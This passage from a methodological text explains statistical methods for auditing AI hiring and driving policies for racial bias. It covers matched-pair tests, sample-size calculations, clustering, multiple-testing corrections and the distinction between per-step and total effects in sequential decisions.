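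A cloned driving policy may instead be a single network that turns camera images directly into pedal movements, with no separate detector to inspect. The auditor can then vary visibility separately from skin tone by changing the street lighting or the colour of the pedestrian's coat. A gap that disappears in good light is more likely to come from poor perception, while a gap that stays the same size in every light is more likely to come from the decision. Neither result is conclusive. For example, the human drivers may have been more willing to drive past Black pedestrians after dark, and a network that copied them would also show a gap that disappeared in good light.

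## Measuring the gap: estimators, noise and sample size

Even a carefully built audit can mistake noise for bias, or miss real bias because it is too small. The arithmetic for avoiding both errors starts from counting pairs. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen language models pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level job postings in the United States. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and different names. The model answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone screen. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, gave these answers:

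| Answers within the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same answer for both names | 22,628 |
| Yes only for the White name | 953 |
| Yes only for the Black name | 443 |
| Total | 24,024 |

The audited gap is the callback rate for White names minus the rate for Black names. A pair with two yeses adds one to each group's count, and a pair with two noes adds nothing to either, so both kinds cancel. If $b$ pairs favour the White name, $c$ favour the Black name and there are $n$ pairs in all, then

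$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{953-443}{24{,}024} = 2.12 \text{ percentage points}.$$

*McNemar's test*, the standard significance test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses only the discordant pairs. If neither group had an advantage, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either name, like a coin toss. The number favouring the White name would then average $(b+c)/2$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{b+c}/2$. Here that is 698, give or take about 19, and the actual count of 953 is almost fourteen standard deviations higher. The test statistic is the square of that distance, after a small correction for the fact that counts are whole numbers:

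$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{509^2}{1{,}396} \approx 186.$$

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. When there are only a few discordant pairs, it is safer to calculate the coin-toss probability directly. For example, a fair coin tossed 12 times produces a split at least as uneven as nine to three about 15% of the time.

The pairs that agree don't affect the test, but they affect the size of the gap. If the same 953 and 443 pairs had come from an audit of 2,000 pairs, the statistic would still be 186, but the gap would be 25.5 points.

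An auditor should also report the share of pairs that are discordant, which is 5.8% here. If those pairs had split evenly, the gap and the evidence for it would both be zero, even though one candidate in seventeen got different answers under the two names. Some of those differences might come from individual names, and some might be noise. Submitting the same version twice shows how much is noise. If identical applications get different answers 5% of the time, a discordant share of 5.8% is mostly noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar null test, which compares two samples from the same model.

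### How many pairs an audit needs

An auditor can work out the sample size by first scoring each pair +1 if the decisions favour the White name, −1 if they favour the Black name and 0 if the pair is concordant. The average score is the gap, $\delta$. The average squared score is the discordant share, $p_d$, because squaring turns both +1 and −1 into 1. The variance of one pair's score is therefore $p_d - \delta^2$, or $p_d$ if there is no gap.

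At the 5% level, the auditor reports a gap when the average score is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true gap must lie a further 0.842 standard errors beyond it:

$$\delta = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_d}{n}} + 0.842\sqrt{\frac{p_d-\delta^2}{n}}.$$

Solving for the number of pairs gives

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_d} + 0.842\sqrt{p_d-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

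With 5.8% of pairs discordant, detecting a gap of 2 points takes about 1,140 pairs, or 2,280 decisions. In an unpaired audit, where each group gets different applications, the variance of a single decision at a 50% callback rate is 0.25. The number needed in each group is then

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.842)^2\,(0.25+0.25)}{0.02^2} \approx 9{,}800,$$

which makes 19,600 decisions in total. A rate of 50% is the worst case for the unpaired design. If employers call back 10% of one group and 8% of the other, about 3,200 applications per group are enough.

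The number of pairs depends heavily on both the gap and the discordant share:

| Discordant share | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 4,550 | 1,140 | 180 |
| 10% | 7,850 | 1,960 | 310 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,920 | 630 |
| 50% | 39,200 | 9,810 | 1,570 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed to detect it. In the bottom row, the policy decides every application by an independent coin toss, so pairing does not reduce the sample size needed. A policy that samples its actions can behave almost this randomly on borderline cases, though using the same random draws for both members of a pair can lower the share of discordant pairs.

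Researchers who audit human employers do the same calculation, but they rarely know the discordant share before they start. If they plan for 5.8% and the true share is 10%, their 1,140 pairs will detect a 2-point gap only 57% of the time. An auditor of software can first run a few hundred pairs to estimate the share. *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (2025) extends the power calculations to audits that vary several signals at once, such as race and class.

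### Pairs that share a base case or a name

The formula above treats every pair as independent. But Gao and colleagues built four pairs for each of 6,006 job postings, and a model that was unusually sensitive to names for one posting might have shown that sensitivity in all four pairs. They therefore computed their confidence interval by repeatedly resampling whole postings instead of single pairs, which gave a range of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

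The simple formula gives the same interval to two decimal places, so in this audit the four pairs provided about as much information as four pairs from different postings. If the four pairs had always given the same result, the standard error would have doubled and the interval would have run from about 1.5 to 2.7.

Ignoring clusters can understate the standard error much more. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined language model tests in which many questions concern the same passage of text. On one of these, accounting for the grouping by passage tripled the standard error. On a mathematics test that poses the same problems in several languages, accounting for clusters nearly doubled it. An audit that reuses each résumé with many names, or rewords each prompt several ways, has the same structure.

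Auditors who analyse pairs by regression often include a separate intercept for each pair and cluster the standard errors by application. The two residuals within a pair are then equal in size and opposite in sign, so the estimated variance is half what it should be, and a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has one of about 16.5%. Clustering by pair, or by base case if several pairs share one, avoids this.

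Names form clusters too. Gao and colleagues drew names from fixed lists, so the same name recurred across many postings, and their interval doesn't account for this. Suppose the callback rate varies between names within each group with a standard deviation of one percentage point. With twenty names per group, the choice of names alone adds a standard error of $\sqrt{2/20}$, or 0.32 points, however many postings the auditor uses. The interval would then run from about 1.4 to 2.8 points, and with five names per group from about 0.8 to 3.4. A claim about Black and White names in general needs this wider interval, but the original one is enough for a claim about only the names on the list.

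Vohra and Ravikiran allowed for both problems by giving each name and each base profile its own random effect in their regressions. The effects of individual names varied very little, and leaving out any one name changed no main estimate by more than 0.02 standard deviations. The base profiles are a more serious limit. The researchers warn that conclusions about other profiles rest on only twelve base profiles per field, however many requests they sent.

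### Why more queries do not replace more cases

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates *prediction noise*, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, from *data noise*, which comes from the test containing one set of questions rather than another. Running each application several times and averaging the answers reduces only the prediction noise.

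Miller's formula for comparing two models on the same questions also fits an audit, with two versions of an application taking the place of two models. If the auditor runs each version $K$ times on $n$ base cases, the variance of the measured gap is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{K}\right).$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of one version's repeated decisions, assumed equal for the two versions, and $\omega^2$ is the variance of the name's true effect across base cases. Increasing $K$ reduces only the second term, while increasing $n$ reduces both.

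In Miller's example, the smallest difference that a test with 198 questions, each answered once, can reliably detect is 13.2 points. Answering each question ten times lowers this minimum to 7.5 points, but even unlimited answers per question would lower it only to about 6.6. Using ten times as many questions, each answered once, would lower it to 4.2.

Repeats are still useful when base cases are scarce. Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise when models are compared on the same questions. On a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically had to differ by 11 points before an unpaired comparison was significant. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over repeats reduced it to between 2 and 4. The reduction could be similar in an audit if a name has roughly the same effect on every file. But repeating a test on twelve résumés makes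 the result more precise only for those résumés, and it cannot reveal a penalty that appears only in kinds of application the auditor left out.

If the developer lets the auditor read the probability of "yes" directly, a single query can replace the repeats. This works only when the model answers without first writing out its reasoning. Miller warns against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under test. In one of his examples, a model is right two thirds of the time on average when it samples its answers, but three quarters of the time when it always gives the most likely one. Changing the decoding rule can also change an audited gap, as it did for the drivers whose 15-point gap became 100 points or nothing. Gao and colleagues ran every model at temperature zero, so their gaps describe the models at that setting.

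Prompt wording also adds variation that repeated queries don't reduce. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied systems in which a language model grades text. Ordinary standard errors ignore the effects of prompt wording and the choice of grading model, and in his applications they were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. The problem gets worse in larger samples, because the confidence interval shrinks around a value that depends on one arbitrary wording. An auditor can test a single prompt if the deployed hiring policy always uses it, but needs several to support a claim about how a model treats applicants in general.

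### Testing many gaps at once

An audit of fourteen models involves at least fourteen tests. If none of the models treated the groups differently and the tests were independent, there would be a 51% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.05/14, or 0.0036. The p-value for GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is well below this threshold. Two other models in Gao and colleagues' audit had p-values of 0.019 and 0.041, so their gaps are not significant after the correction.

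Bonferroni is strict, and with dozens of tests it can hide real gaps. Many auditors prefer the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which limits the expected share of reported findings that are false. The auditor sorts $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times $0.05/m$, and counts it and every smaller one as findings. With 34 tests, the smallest p-value must be below about 0.0015 to pass on its own, but the fourth smallest can be as high as about 0.0059.

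Either correction works only if the auditor counts every test that was run. An auditor who tries every combination of three prompts, two output formats and five groups, then reports only the largest gap, has run thirty tests without correcting for any of them. Choosing the main comparison before collecting data, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, prevents this.

### Claiming that there is no gap

A non-significant result can mean that the policy treats the groups alike, or that the audit was too small to detect a difference. To help readers tell these apart, an auditor can report the *detection floor*, the smallest gap that the audit had an 80% chance of detecting. It is about 2.8 times the standard error.

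Vohra and Ravikiran's floor was less than half a percentage point for yes-or-no hiring decisions. In their first ranking experiment in hiring, it was 0.25 positions, nearly four times Lukk's 0.067-position effect for charitable aid. Adding more data lowered the ranking floor to 0.074 positions, still slightly too high to detect an effect of Lukk's size 80% of the time.

An *equivalence test* checks whether any gap is too small to matter, whereas the usual test checks whether there is a gap at all. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter. The auditor then runs two tests, one for each direction, to see whether the data rule out a gap beyond the margin. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the auditor can claim that any gap is smaller than the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin on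 both sides.

For ranking in hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran set the equivalence margin at Lukk's 0.067 positions. The 90% interval from their first experiment reached 0.174, so they could not claim equivalence. With the added data, the interval reached only 0.052, and the equivalence test succeeded.

For ratings, Vohra and Ravikiran set the equivalence margin at 0.090 points, Lukk's estimate of the advantage for Black claimants. Their own estimate was 0.047, with a 90% interval that reached 0.084, so the ratings also passed the equivalence test. The uncorrected 95% interval just excluded zero, but the two results are compatible because a gap can be larger than zero and still smaller than the margin. They also note that their intervals leave out variation between repeated runs, so the true bounds may be a little wider.

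Their choice of margins suits a replication because it shows whether an effect is smaller than one an earlier study found, but it doesn't show that a smaller gap is harmless. An auditor of a hiring system might set the margin by working out how many applicants would lose an interview because of a given gap. If the system screens a million applicants from the disadvantaged group, even a gap of half a percentage point means 5,000 lost interviews.

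Showing that there is no meaningful gap takes slightly more data than finding one. With 5.8% of pairs discordant and no true gap, an auditor needs about 1,240 pairs for an 80% chance of ruling out gaps of 2 points or more in either direction. Ruling out gaps of 1 point or more takes about 5,000 pairs.

### Choosing queries as the results come in

Most audits use cases fixed in advance. In an adaptive audit, the auditor chooses each new case based on earlier results, which can save many queries.

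Adaptive audits of people usually aim to find individual employers who discriminate. Kline and Walters (2020), in *Reasonable Doubt*, estimated that 17% of employers discriminate by race, and that sending ten applications to each job would identify 7–10% of the discriminating jobs while falsely accusing fewer than 0.2% of the others. Most applications in such a design are wasted because many employers call back nobody.

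*Adaptive Correspondence Experiments* (Avivi, Kline and colleagues, 2021) simulated an auditor who could stop early, using a model fitted to an earlier experiment covering 2,305 jobs. In that model, more than half the jobs had less than a 1% chance of calling back a White applicant, and 79% did not discriminate. At the jobs that did, the odds of a callback were about 36 times higher for a White applicant than for an equivalent Black one.

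The simulated auditor begins with strong applications under White names. If the first three get no callback, which happens at 72% of jobs, it stops. If one gets a callback, the auditor switches to strong applications under Black names. If one of those also gets a callback, it may send a weaker application under a White name to check whether the employer calls nearly everyone. After at most eight applications, it either opens an investigation or moves on. This strategy found about 14% of discriminating jobs with an average of fewer than three applications per job, while a fixed design needed eight per job to find the same share.

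The strategy depends on a pilot study to supply its model. Avivi and colleagues also assumed that no employer discriminates against White applicants, which fitted their data but would be risky to assume of language models. An auditor who did so would drop every file the language model rejected under a White name, and would miss any it would have accepted under a Black name. Gaebler and colleagues found gaps in that direction, so an adaptive audit of a policy should choose at random which version to submit first.

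Adaptive methods can also estimate an average. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, train small models to imitate the scores that the audited system has given so far. Among the many models that fit those scores, the method finds the two that imply the largest and smallest gaps between groups, then queries the audited system on the texts where the two models' scores differ most. Each new score rules out some models, and the audit ends when the largest and smallest gaps are close.

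On a classifier of hateful comments with a large planted disparity, the method needed 144 queries to bring the average error within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for a random sample balanced by group. The 41-fold saving is uncertain because the interval for the 5,956 figure runs from 1,268 to 7,652. When GPT-4.1-mini guessed people's occupations from their biographies, the method needed 340 queries instead of 1,748. With a looser target of 0.05, the saving on this task was small, at 148 queries instead of 212.

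Hartmann and colleagues measured the difference in accuracy between groups, meaning how reliably the system ranks correct cases above incorrect ones for each group, using different real people and known right answers. A system could score equally well for each group and still change its decision when the name on a file changes. Their search could in principle pick the base cases on which a name is most likely to matter, but they did not test this. Their method also takes a lot of computing. When the imitations differ greatly from the audited system, as they did for GPT-4.1-mini, the method's intervals are not guaranteed to contain the true value.

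An auditor who adapts the audit as results come in must also include a stopping rule in the plan, because stopping as soon as a result becomes significant raises the false-alarm rate far above the nominal 5%. If the audit concentrates on borderline files, the auditor must weight each kind of file by how common it is among all applicants to estimate the overall gap.

### Six groups and the size of noise

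Auditors comparing more than two groups often report the spread between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring group. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) show how easily this measure makes noise look like bias. They wrote short profiles with no name, pronoun, age or location, then gave each profile six names, suggesting a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Four models made 7,909 decisions about whether to interview job applicants, approve loans or escalate emergency patients, and gave each case a score. The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Vohra and Ravikiran later took their base profiles from this benchmark.

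Six scores usually spread further apart than two, even when all of them come from the same distribution. Morla and colleagues did not account for this in an early draft, where they divided the average spread among the six versions of a profile by the average difference between two runs of the same version. They read the result, about 2.4, as a substantial disparity.

Their proof needs only elementary probability. Take $k$ independent scores from one distribution, and let $F(x)$ be the probability that a single score is at most $x$. A point $x$ lies between the lowest and highest scores unless all $k$ scores fall below it, which has probability $F(x)^k$, or all fall above it, which has probability $(1-F(x))^k$. Adding up the remaining probability over every $x$ gives the expected spread:

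$$\mathbb{E}[R_k] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left[1 - F(x)^k - (1-F(x))^k\right]dx.$$

For normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is $1.128\sigma$ for two scores and $2.534\sigma$ for six. The ratio is 2.25, so nearly all of the original 2.4 was an artefact. Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model outputs yes at random 10% of the time, two identical applications get different answers 18% of the time, while six do not all get the same answer 47% of the time, which is 2.6 times as often.

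The remedy is to compare the spread among six groups with the spread among six draws of noise. Morla and colleagues estimated the noise from repeated identical calls and calculated the original and corrected ratios for 40 combinations of model, field and instructions. The spread among groups exceeded the noise in 32 combinations under the original comparison, but in only 10 under the corrected one. Those ten mostly came from Llama, whose responses to identical calls were so similar that the estimated noise is close to zero and the ratio means little.

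In the main analysis, the typical corrected ratio was 0.88 among the combinations with a usable noise estimate. In eleven combinations, the whole interval lay below 1, which should rarely happen if the noise estimate is right. The noise estimate may therefore be somewhat too high, which would make the ratio too low.

### Shuffling the labels

A ratio near 1 doesn't rule out a small, consistent difference. To look for one, Morla and colleagues used a *within-set randomisation test*. If the names make no difference, every assignment of a profile's six scores to the six names is equally likely. They shuffled the group labels within each profile 10,000 times, each time recalculating each group's average across profiles and measuring the spread between the highest and lowest averages. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the real one, with a spread at least as large as the real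 one's.

The test doesn't require normally distributed noise, and it keeps each profile's scores together, so a strong candidate can't distort the comparison. The average spread within profiles won't work as the test statistic, because shuffling labels never changes a profile's highest or lowest score, and the p-value would always be 1. With two groups and yes-or-no decisions, the procedure reduces to the exact binomial form of McNemar's test, because shuffling the labels of a discordant pair reverses its direction half the time.

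Four of the 34 combinations in the main analysis remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, all of them in hiring:

| Model | Instructions | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | Decide directly | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Decide directly | 0.005 |
| Claude Fable | Imagine a panel | 0.011 |
| Claude Sonnet | Imagine a panel | 0.042 |

The number of combinations that remain significant after correction depends partly on which tests are grouped together. Morla and colleagues changed their grouping rule after noticing that the original wording counted overlapping data twice. Six combinations would have remained significant under the original wording, and three under a stricter correction.

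The effects are small. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was 1.4 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the standard deviation of the group effects was 0.16 to 0.31 times that of the noise between identical calls. White men's names scored lowest in all four cases. In the case where Sonnet decided directly, it advanced 50% of applicants with White men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names. The ratio of these rates is below the four-fifths threshold that US regulators use as a warning sign, but the threshold does not account for chance, and the audit had only 24 hiring profiles.

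The evidence that White men do worst is weaker than the evidence that the groups differ. The randomisation test doesn't identify which group differs from the others. Two further results just missed significance, and in one of them Black men's names scored lowest, with a larger spread than in any of the four significant results. Morla and colleagues point out that White men's names came last in both the original twelve hiring profiles and the twelve they added later, and put the probability of this at 0.028, or one in thirty-six. That would be right if they had predicted which group would come last. Without such a prediction, the relevant figure is the chance that both sets rank the same group last, whichever group it is, which is one in six. With only five names per group, the result could also be due to the particular names chosen.

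The spread clearly exceeded the noise in only two combinations, both from Llama, and neither was significant in the randomisation test. In both, scores varied more between names than between repeated calls, but no group scored consistently higher. An auditor who relied only on the spread would have reported two disparities and missed the four small differences that the randomisation test found.

The benchmark can detect large effects but often misses moderate ones. With 24 profiles and two runs of each version, a shift in one group's scores of 0.8 noise standard deviations would be significant 98% of the time, and a shift of 0.5 only 66% of the time. Morla and colleagues recommend 36 profiles with three runs each, which would detect the smaller shift 97% of the time. Lending and triage had only twelve profiles each. Haiku also approved 94% of the loans meant to be borderline, which left little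 room for a name to change the decision.

The paper's full title asks whether language-model agents discriminate "when they act", but every decision in the study came from a single model call. In the panel condition, one model imagined an advocate and a sceptic within one reply. In another condition, the model could ask for more information about the applicant, but it received no reply and had to decide anyway. Morla and colleagues disclose this and correct an earlier draft that had described the panel as two agents. They found no general tendency for the gap to grow as the instructions became more elaborate, but a single call can't show whether a gap grows when a policy acts, sees the result and acts again.

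## What a matched pair measures when decisions come in sequence

A hiring policy might decide whether to interview an applicant and later, with any interview notes on file, whether to send the application to a manager. An auditor who submits one application under two names starts with two files that differ only in the name. If the policy interviews only one of the applicants, the files also differ in their interview notes by the time of the second decision. A difference in that decision could then come from the name, the missing interview, or both.

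The same thing happens on the road. Suppose a car slows early for a White pedestrian but not for a Black pedestrian. Two seconds later it is approaching the White pedestrian at 15 miles per hour and the Black pedestrian at 30. Even if the policy ignores race from then on, it may stop for the White pedestrian and drive past the Black pedestrian, because stopping from 30 takes much more distance.

### Total and per-step effects

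An episode consists of decisions numbered from 1 to $T$. The *history* $h_t$ is all the information the policy has at decision $t$ except the group signal $g$. It includes the starting case, the policy's earlier actions and what followed from them. The policy takes action $a_t$ with probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$, and the response to that action is added to the history before the next decision. The episode ends with an outcome $Y$, which might be 1 if the application reaches a manager and 0 if it doesn't.

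The *total effect* is the effect of the starting group signal on the outcome of the whole episode, through every step. For groups A and B,

$$\text{total effect} = \mathbb{E}[Y(A)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(B)],$$

where $Y(g)$ is the outcome when the same starting case carries signal $g$ throughout. The *per-step effect* is the effect of the group signal on one decision, with everything that came before held fixed. For a yes-or-no decision it is

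$$\tau_t(h) = \pi(\text{yes} \mid h, A) - \pi(\text{yes} \mid h, B).$$

A set of starting cases has one total effect, but there is a separate per-step effect for every history the policy might face.

To see how the two are related, imagine changing the signal partway through an episode. Let $W_t$ be the average outcome when the policy sees signal A for the first $t$ decisions and signal B for the rest. Then $W_T$ is the average outcome for group A, $W_0$ is the average for group B, and the total effect is the sum of the differences $W_t - W_{t-1}$. Each difference comes from changing the signal at decision $t$ alone, so

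$$\text{total effect} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{h_t \sim A}\big[\tau_t(h_t)\, s_t(h_t)\big].$$

The stake $s_t(h_t)$ is how much a yes rather than a no at that point raises the expected outcome if the policy receives signal B from then on. The average runs over the histories that arise when the policy receives signal A. The formula assumes that only the policy reacts to the group signal. If a human interviewer also treats the groups differently, the total effect includes the effect of that treatment.

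Small differences at each step can add up. Suppose an applicant must pass ten automated screening questions, and at each one the policy passes 98% of group A and 97% of group B. About 82% of group A and 74% of group B will pass all ten. If the policy's random draws are independent, an auditor needs about 3,800 pairs to detect the one-point gap at any single question, but only about 430 pairs of complete episodes to detect the eight-point gap in outcomes. Both tests take a similar amount of computing, since each episode can contain ten decisions, but applicants experience the eight-point gap.

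### An equal decision after an unequal one

Suppose a policy interviews 80% of applicants from group A and 60% of otherwise identical applicants from group B. It then advances half of the applicants it interviewed and a fifth of the rest, whatever their group. The success rates are

$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 44\% \quad\text{for A}, \qquad 0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 38\% \quad\text{for B}.$$

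The total effect is six percentage points, but an auditor who tests only the decision to advance will find no effect. Under either name, the policy advances 50% of applicants with the same interview on file and 20% of those with no interview, so the per-step effect at that decision is zero for every history.

The six points come entirely from the interview decision. Its per-step effect is 20 points, and its stake is 30 points, because an interview raises the chance of advancing from 20% to 50%. Multiplying 0.20 by 0.30 gives 0.06.

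An auditor who runs complete episodes could make the opposite mistake. The log would show the policy advancing 44% of group A and 38% of group B, which looks like unequal treatment at that stage. Suppose the auditor uses the same random draws for both members of a pair, so that whenever the policy interviews the B version, it also interviews the A version. In 80% of pairs, both members have the same interview history, and the policy advances them at equal rates. In the other 20%, only the A version had an interview, and the policy advances 50% of the A versions and 20% of the B versions. The whole gap comes from these pairs, whose histories already differed before the policy decided whom to advance.

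Unequal decisions can also cancel out. If the policy advanced 60% of the group B applicants it interviewed and left its other rates unchanged, 44% of group B would succeed, the same share as group A, and the total effect would be zero. Yet the policy would still interview group B less often and then favour those it did interview, so some group B applicants would still lose an interview because of their names.

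### When the group treated worse appears to do better

Comparing only the people who reached a later stage can reverse the direction of the measured gap between groups. In the next example, half of the applicants in each group are strong and half are borderline, and only those who are interviewed can be hired.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants who get an interview | 100% | 100% |
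| Borderline applicants who get an interview | 100% | 50% |
| Strong interviewees who get the job | 90% | 90% |
| Borderline interviewees who get the job | 40% | 30% |
| All interviewees who get the job | 65% | 70% |
| All applicants who get the job | 65% | 52.5% |

The policy treats strong applicants from both groups alike, but it puts borderline applicants from group B at a disadvantage twice. Among interviewees, group B still does better by five points, because the policy has already turned away half of group B's borderline applicants. As a result, two thirds of group B's interviewees are strong, compared with half of group A's.

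As with pedestrians whom the car failed to detect, the auditor corrects for this by keeping only the pairs in which both versions got an interview. In those pairs, 73.3% of the A versions and 70% of the B versions get the job. The 3.3-point gap now has the right sign, but it covers only the hiring decision, and only for the kinds of applicant who got an interview under both names. The total effect is 12.5 points, almost four times as large.

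### Records that begin after the first decision

Police records have this problem in a severe form, because they usually cover only the people officers stopped. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) gives a hypothetical example in which officers stop white civilians only when they see a serious crime, such as an assault, but stop other civilians whatever they are doing. Officers then use force in a larger share of the stops of white civilians, because those stops are more dangerous. An analyst who compared the stops would wrongly conclude that the police were biased against white people.

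Knox and colleagues classify encounters by whether an officer would stop a civilian of another race in the same circumstances. In an *always-stop* encounter, the officer would stop the civilian regardless of race. In a *racial stop*, the officer stops a minority civilian but would have let a white one pass. If officers never do the reverse, the white civilians in the records all come from always-stop encounters, while the minority civilians come from both kinds.

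Let $\rho$ be the share of minority stops that are racial stops. If officers meet both groups in otherwise comparable circumstances, and use force only on people they stop, the effect of race on force among the minority civilians they stopped is

$$\text{true gap} = \text{observed gap} + \rho \times \text{rate of force in stops of white civilians}.$$

This formula also works for the hiring example, with interviews in place of stops and jobs in place of force. The policy selects group A more readily, so group A takes the place of the minority civilians. A quarter of group A's interviewees would not have got an interview under a group B name. The formula gives $-5 + 0.25 \times 70 = 12.5$ points, which is the total effect.

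Knox and colleagues applied their method to about five million stops by New York City police between 2003 and 2013. The estimated number of Black and Hispanic civilians handcuffed because of their race was 10,000 if stops were assumed to be unbiased, and about 56,000 after correcting for bias in stops. The correction also raised the estimated share of force against these groups that was discriminatory from 10% to 39%.

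Those figures depend heavily on $\rho$, and the police records contain almost no information about it. Knox and colleagues took values of around a third from earlier research. *Corrigendum* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2026) reports that a coding error had set $\rho$ at 0.35 instead of 0.32 in some estimates for Black civilians, but correcting it changed the numbers only slightly. Uncertainty about the true value of $\rho$ matters much more than this error.

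To estimate the total effect across all encounters, researchers would also need to know how many people of each race officers encountered in comparable circumstances, including those they let pass. An auditor who submits every test case to a policy already has these counts, but one working from a driving log that saved only the moments when the car braked would lack them, as the police researchers do.

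### What the later decision-maker knew

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, replied that researchers can still measure discrimination in a later decision, even if an earlier one was discriminatory. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads reports on arrested people and decides whom to charge. After an arrest, a researcher could in principle change the race stated in the report before the prosecutor reads it. What the prosecutor later perceives cannot affect the arrest, so the researcher can treat the arrest as fixed.

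Without such an experiment, the researcher can compare charging rates between reports that are alike in everything except race. This works under a condition Gaebler and colleagues call *subset ignorability*. Among people who reached the later stage with the same recorded details, the race the prosecutor perceives must be unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide under either perception. It fails if, for example, prosecutors also read witness statements that the researcher doesn't have, and those statements are more common in white people's cases.

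In the hiring example, comparing strong interviewees with strong ones and borderline with borderline gives the correct per-step effects, gaps of zero and ten points. An analyst who couldn't tell strong from borderline would again find group B ahead by five points. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the records contain everything the later decision-maker used. That assumption is plausible for a prosecutor who reads only a file. It is much less plausible for an officer on the street, whose suspicion may affect both whether to stop someone and whether to use force. Knox and colleagues reject the assumption for that case.

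The two groups of researchers also want to measure different things. Even with perfect records, comparing matched interviewees measures only the hiring decision and leaves out the borderline group B applicants who were never interviewed.

Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is harder to apply when one person makes both decisions, as when an officer stops someone and then uses force. It is hard to imagine changing the civilian's race between the stop and the use of force. A learned policy may also make every decision in an episode, but an auditor can pause it, change the name in the file and let it continue. The comparison is then an experiment, so the auditor does not have to assume that the records are complete.

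As in any matched pair, everything in the history must be consistent with the new name, including the pronouns in the interview notes. The policy also has to process the edited history from the beginning, so that no trace of the old name remains in its memory.

### Where an episode starts and ends

Whether an effect counts as total depends on where the episode starts. Gaebler and colleagues point out that the total effect of race for people the police have stopped is also a later-stage effect for the larger population of people officers have spotted. The episode could start even earlier, with the decision to patrol the neighbourhood. Similarly, a hiring episode could start when a policy processes an application or when it selects who sees the job advertisement.

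Changing the starting point can reverse the sign of the result. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) imagine three economists studying whether doctors recommend cancer screening equally to Black and white patients. A nurse takes each patient's history, and a doctor reads the nurse's notes before deciding.

The first economist gives doctors identical notes for patients of both races and finds that the doctors recommend screening slightly less often for white patients. The second gives patients identical stories to tell the nurse and finds that white patients are slightly more likely to get a recommendation, because nurses describe white patients' histories in more serious language. The third compares patients who have the same cancer status and finds that white patients are much more likely to get a recommendation, partly because Black patients more often lack information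 about their family's medical history.

All three results are correct. The first is a per-step effect, and the second is the total effect of an episode that starts with the nurse. The third also includes differences that arose long before the appointment. Auditing a policy that summarises cases for itself before deciding could produce the same disagreement between the first two results.

Decisions late in the episode also matter. *Evidence from Field Experiments in Hiring Shows Substantial Additional Racial Discrimination* examines 12 experiments that continued past the callback to the job offer and finds substantial further discrimination at that stage. A policy that invites applicants equally could likewise treat them unequally once interviews begin.

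### The iterated audit

Bohren and colleagues developed the *iterated audit* to separate the effects of earlier and later decisions. In their terms, *direct discrimination* is unequal treatment in the decision under study, *systemic discrimination* is the part of a gap that comes from discrimination elsewhere, and total discrimination is the sum of the two.

Their first iterated audit built on an experiment by Pager (2003), in which 34% of white testers but only 14% of equally qualified Black testers progressed through applications for entry-level jobs. If employers behave this way, Black applicants will have less work experience the next time they apply. Bohren and colleagues therefore made three sets of six résumés, with otherwise similar content:

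| Names | Résumés with entry-level experience | Difference from the first row |
|---|---|---|
| White | 2 of 6 | – |
| Black | 2 of 6 | Direct discrimination |
| Black | 1 of 6 | Total discrimination |

The researchers recruited 208 hiring managers, gave each four randomly chosen résumés and asked them to rate from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to hire each applicant. The managers had an incentive to answer honestly because the researchers used their ratings to match them with real candidates.

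Résumés with Black names and less experience scored 0.46 points lower than those with White names, or 19% of a standard deviation. When the experience was the same, Black names scored only 0.075 points lower, which was not statistically significant. The remaining 0.39 points came from the difference in experience. The researchers had told the managers about Pager's results, so the managers could have allowed for the missing experience, but any allowance they made did not remove the gap.

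The split between direct and systemic discrimination is much less certain than these figures suggest. The standard error of the direct part is 0.208 points, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.33 to 0.48 and includes both zero and the total gap. The systemic part is significant only at the 10% level. The experiment gives reasonable evidence of a total gap, but it cannot show that the managers treated identical résumés alike.

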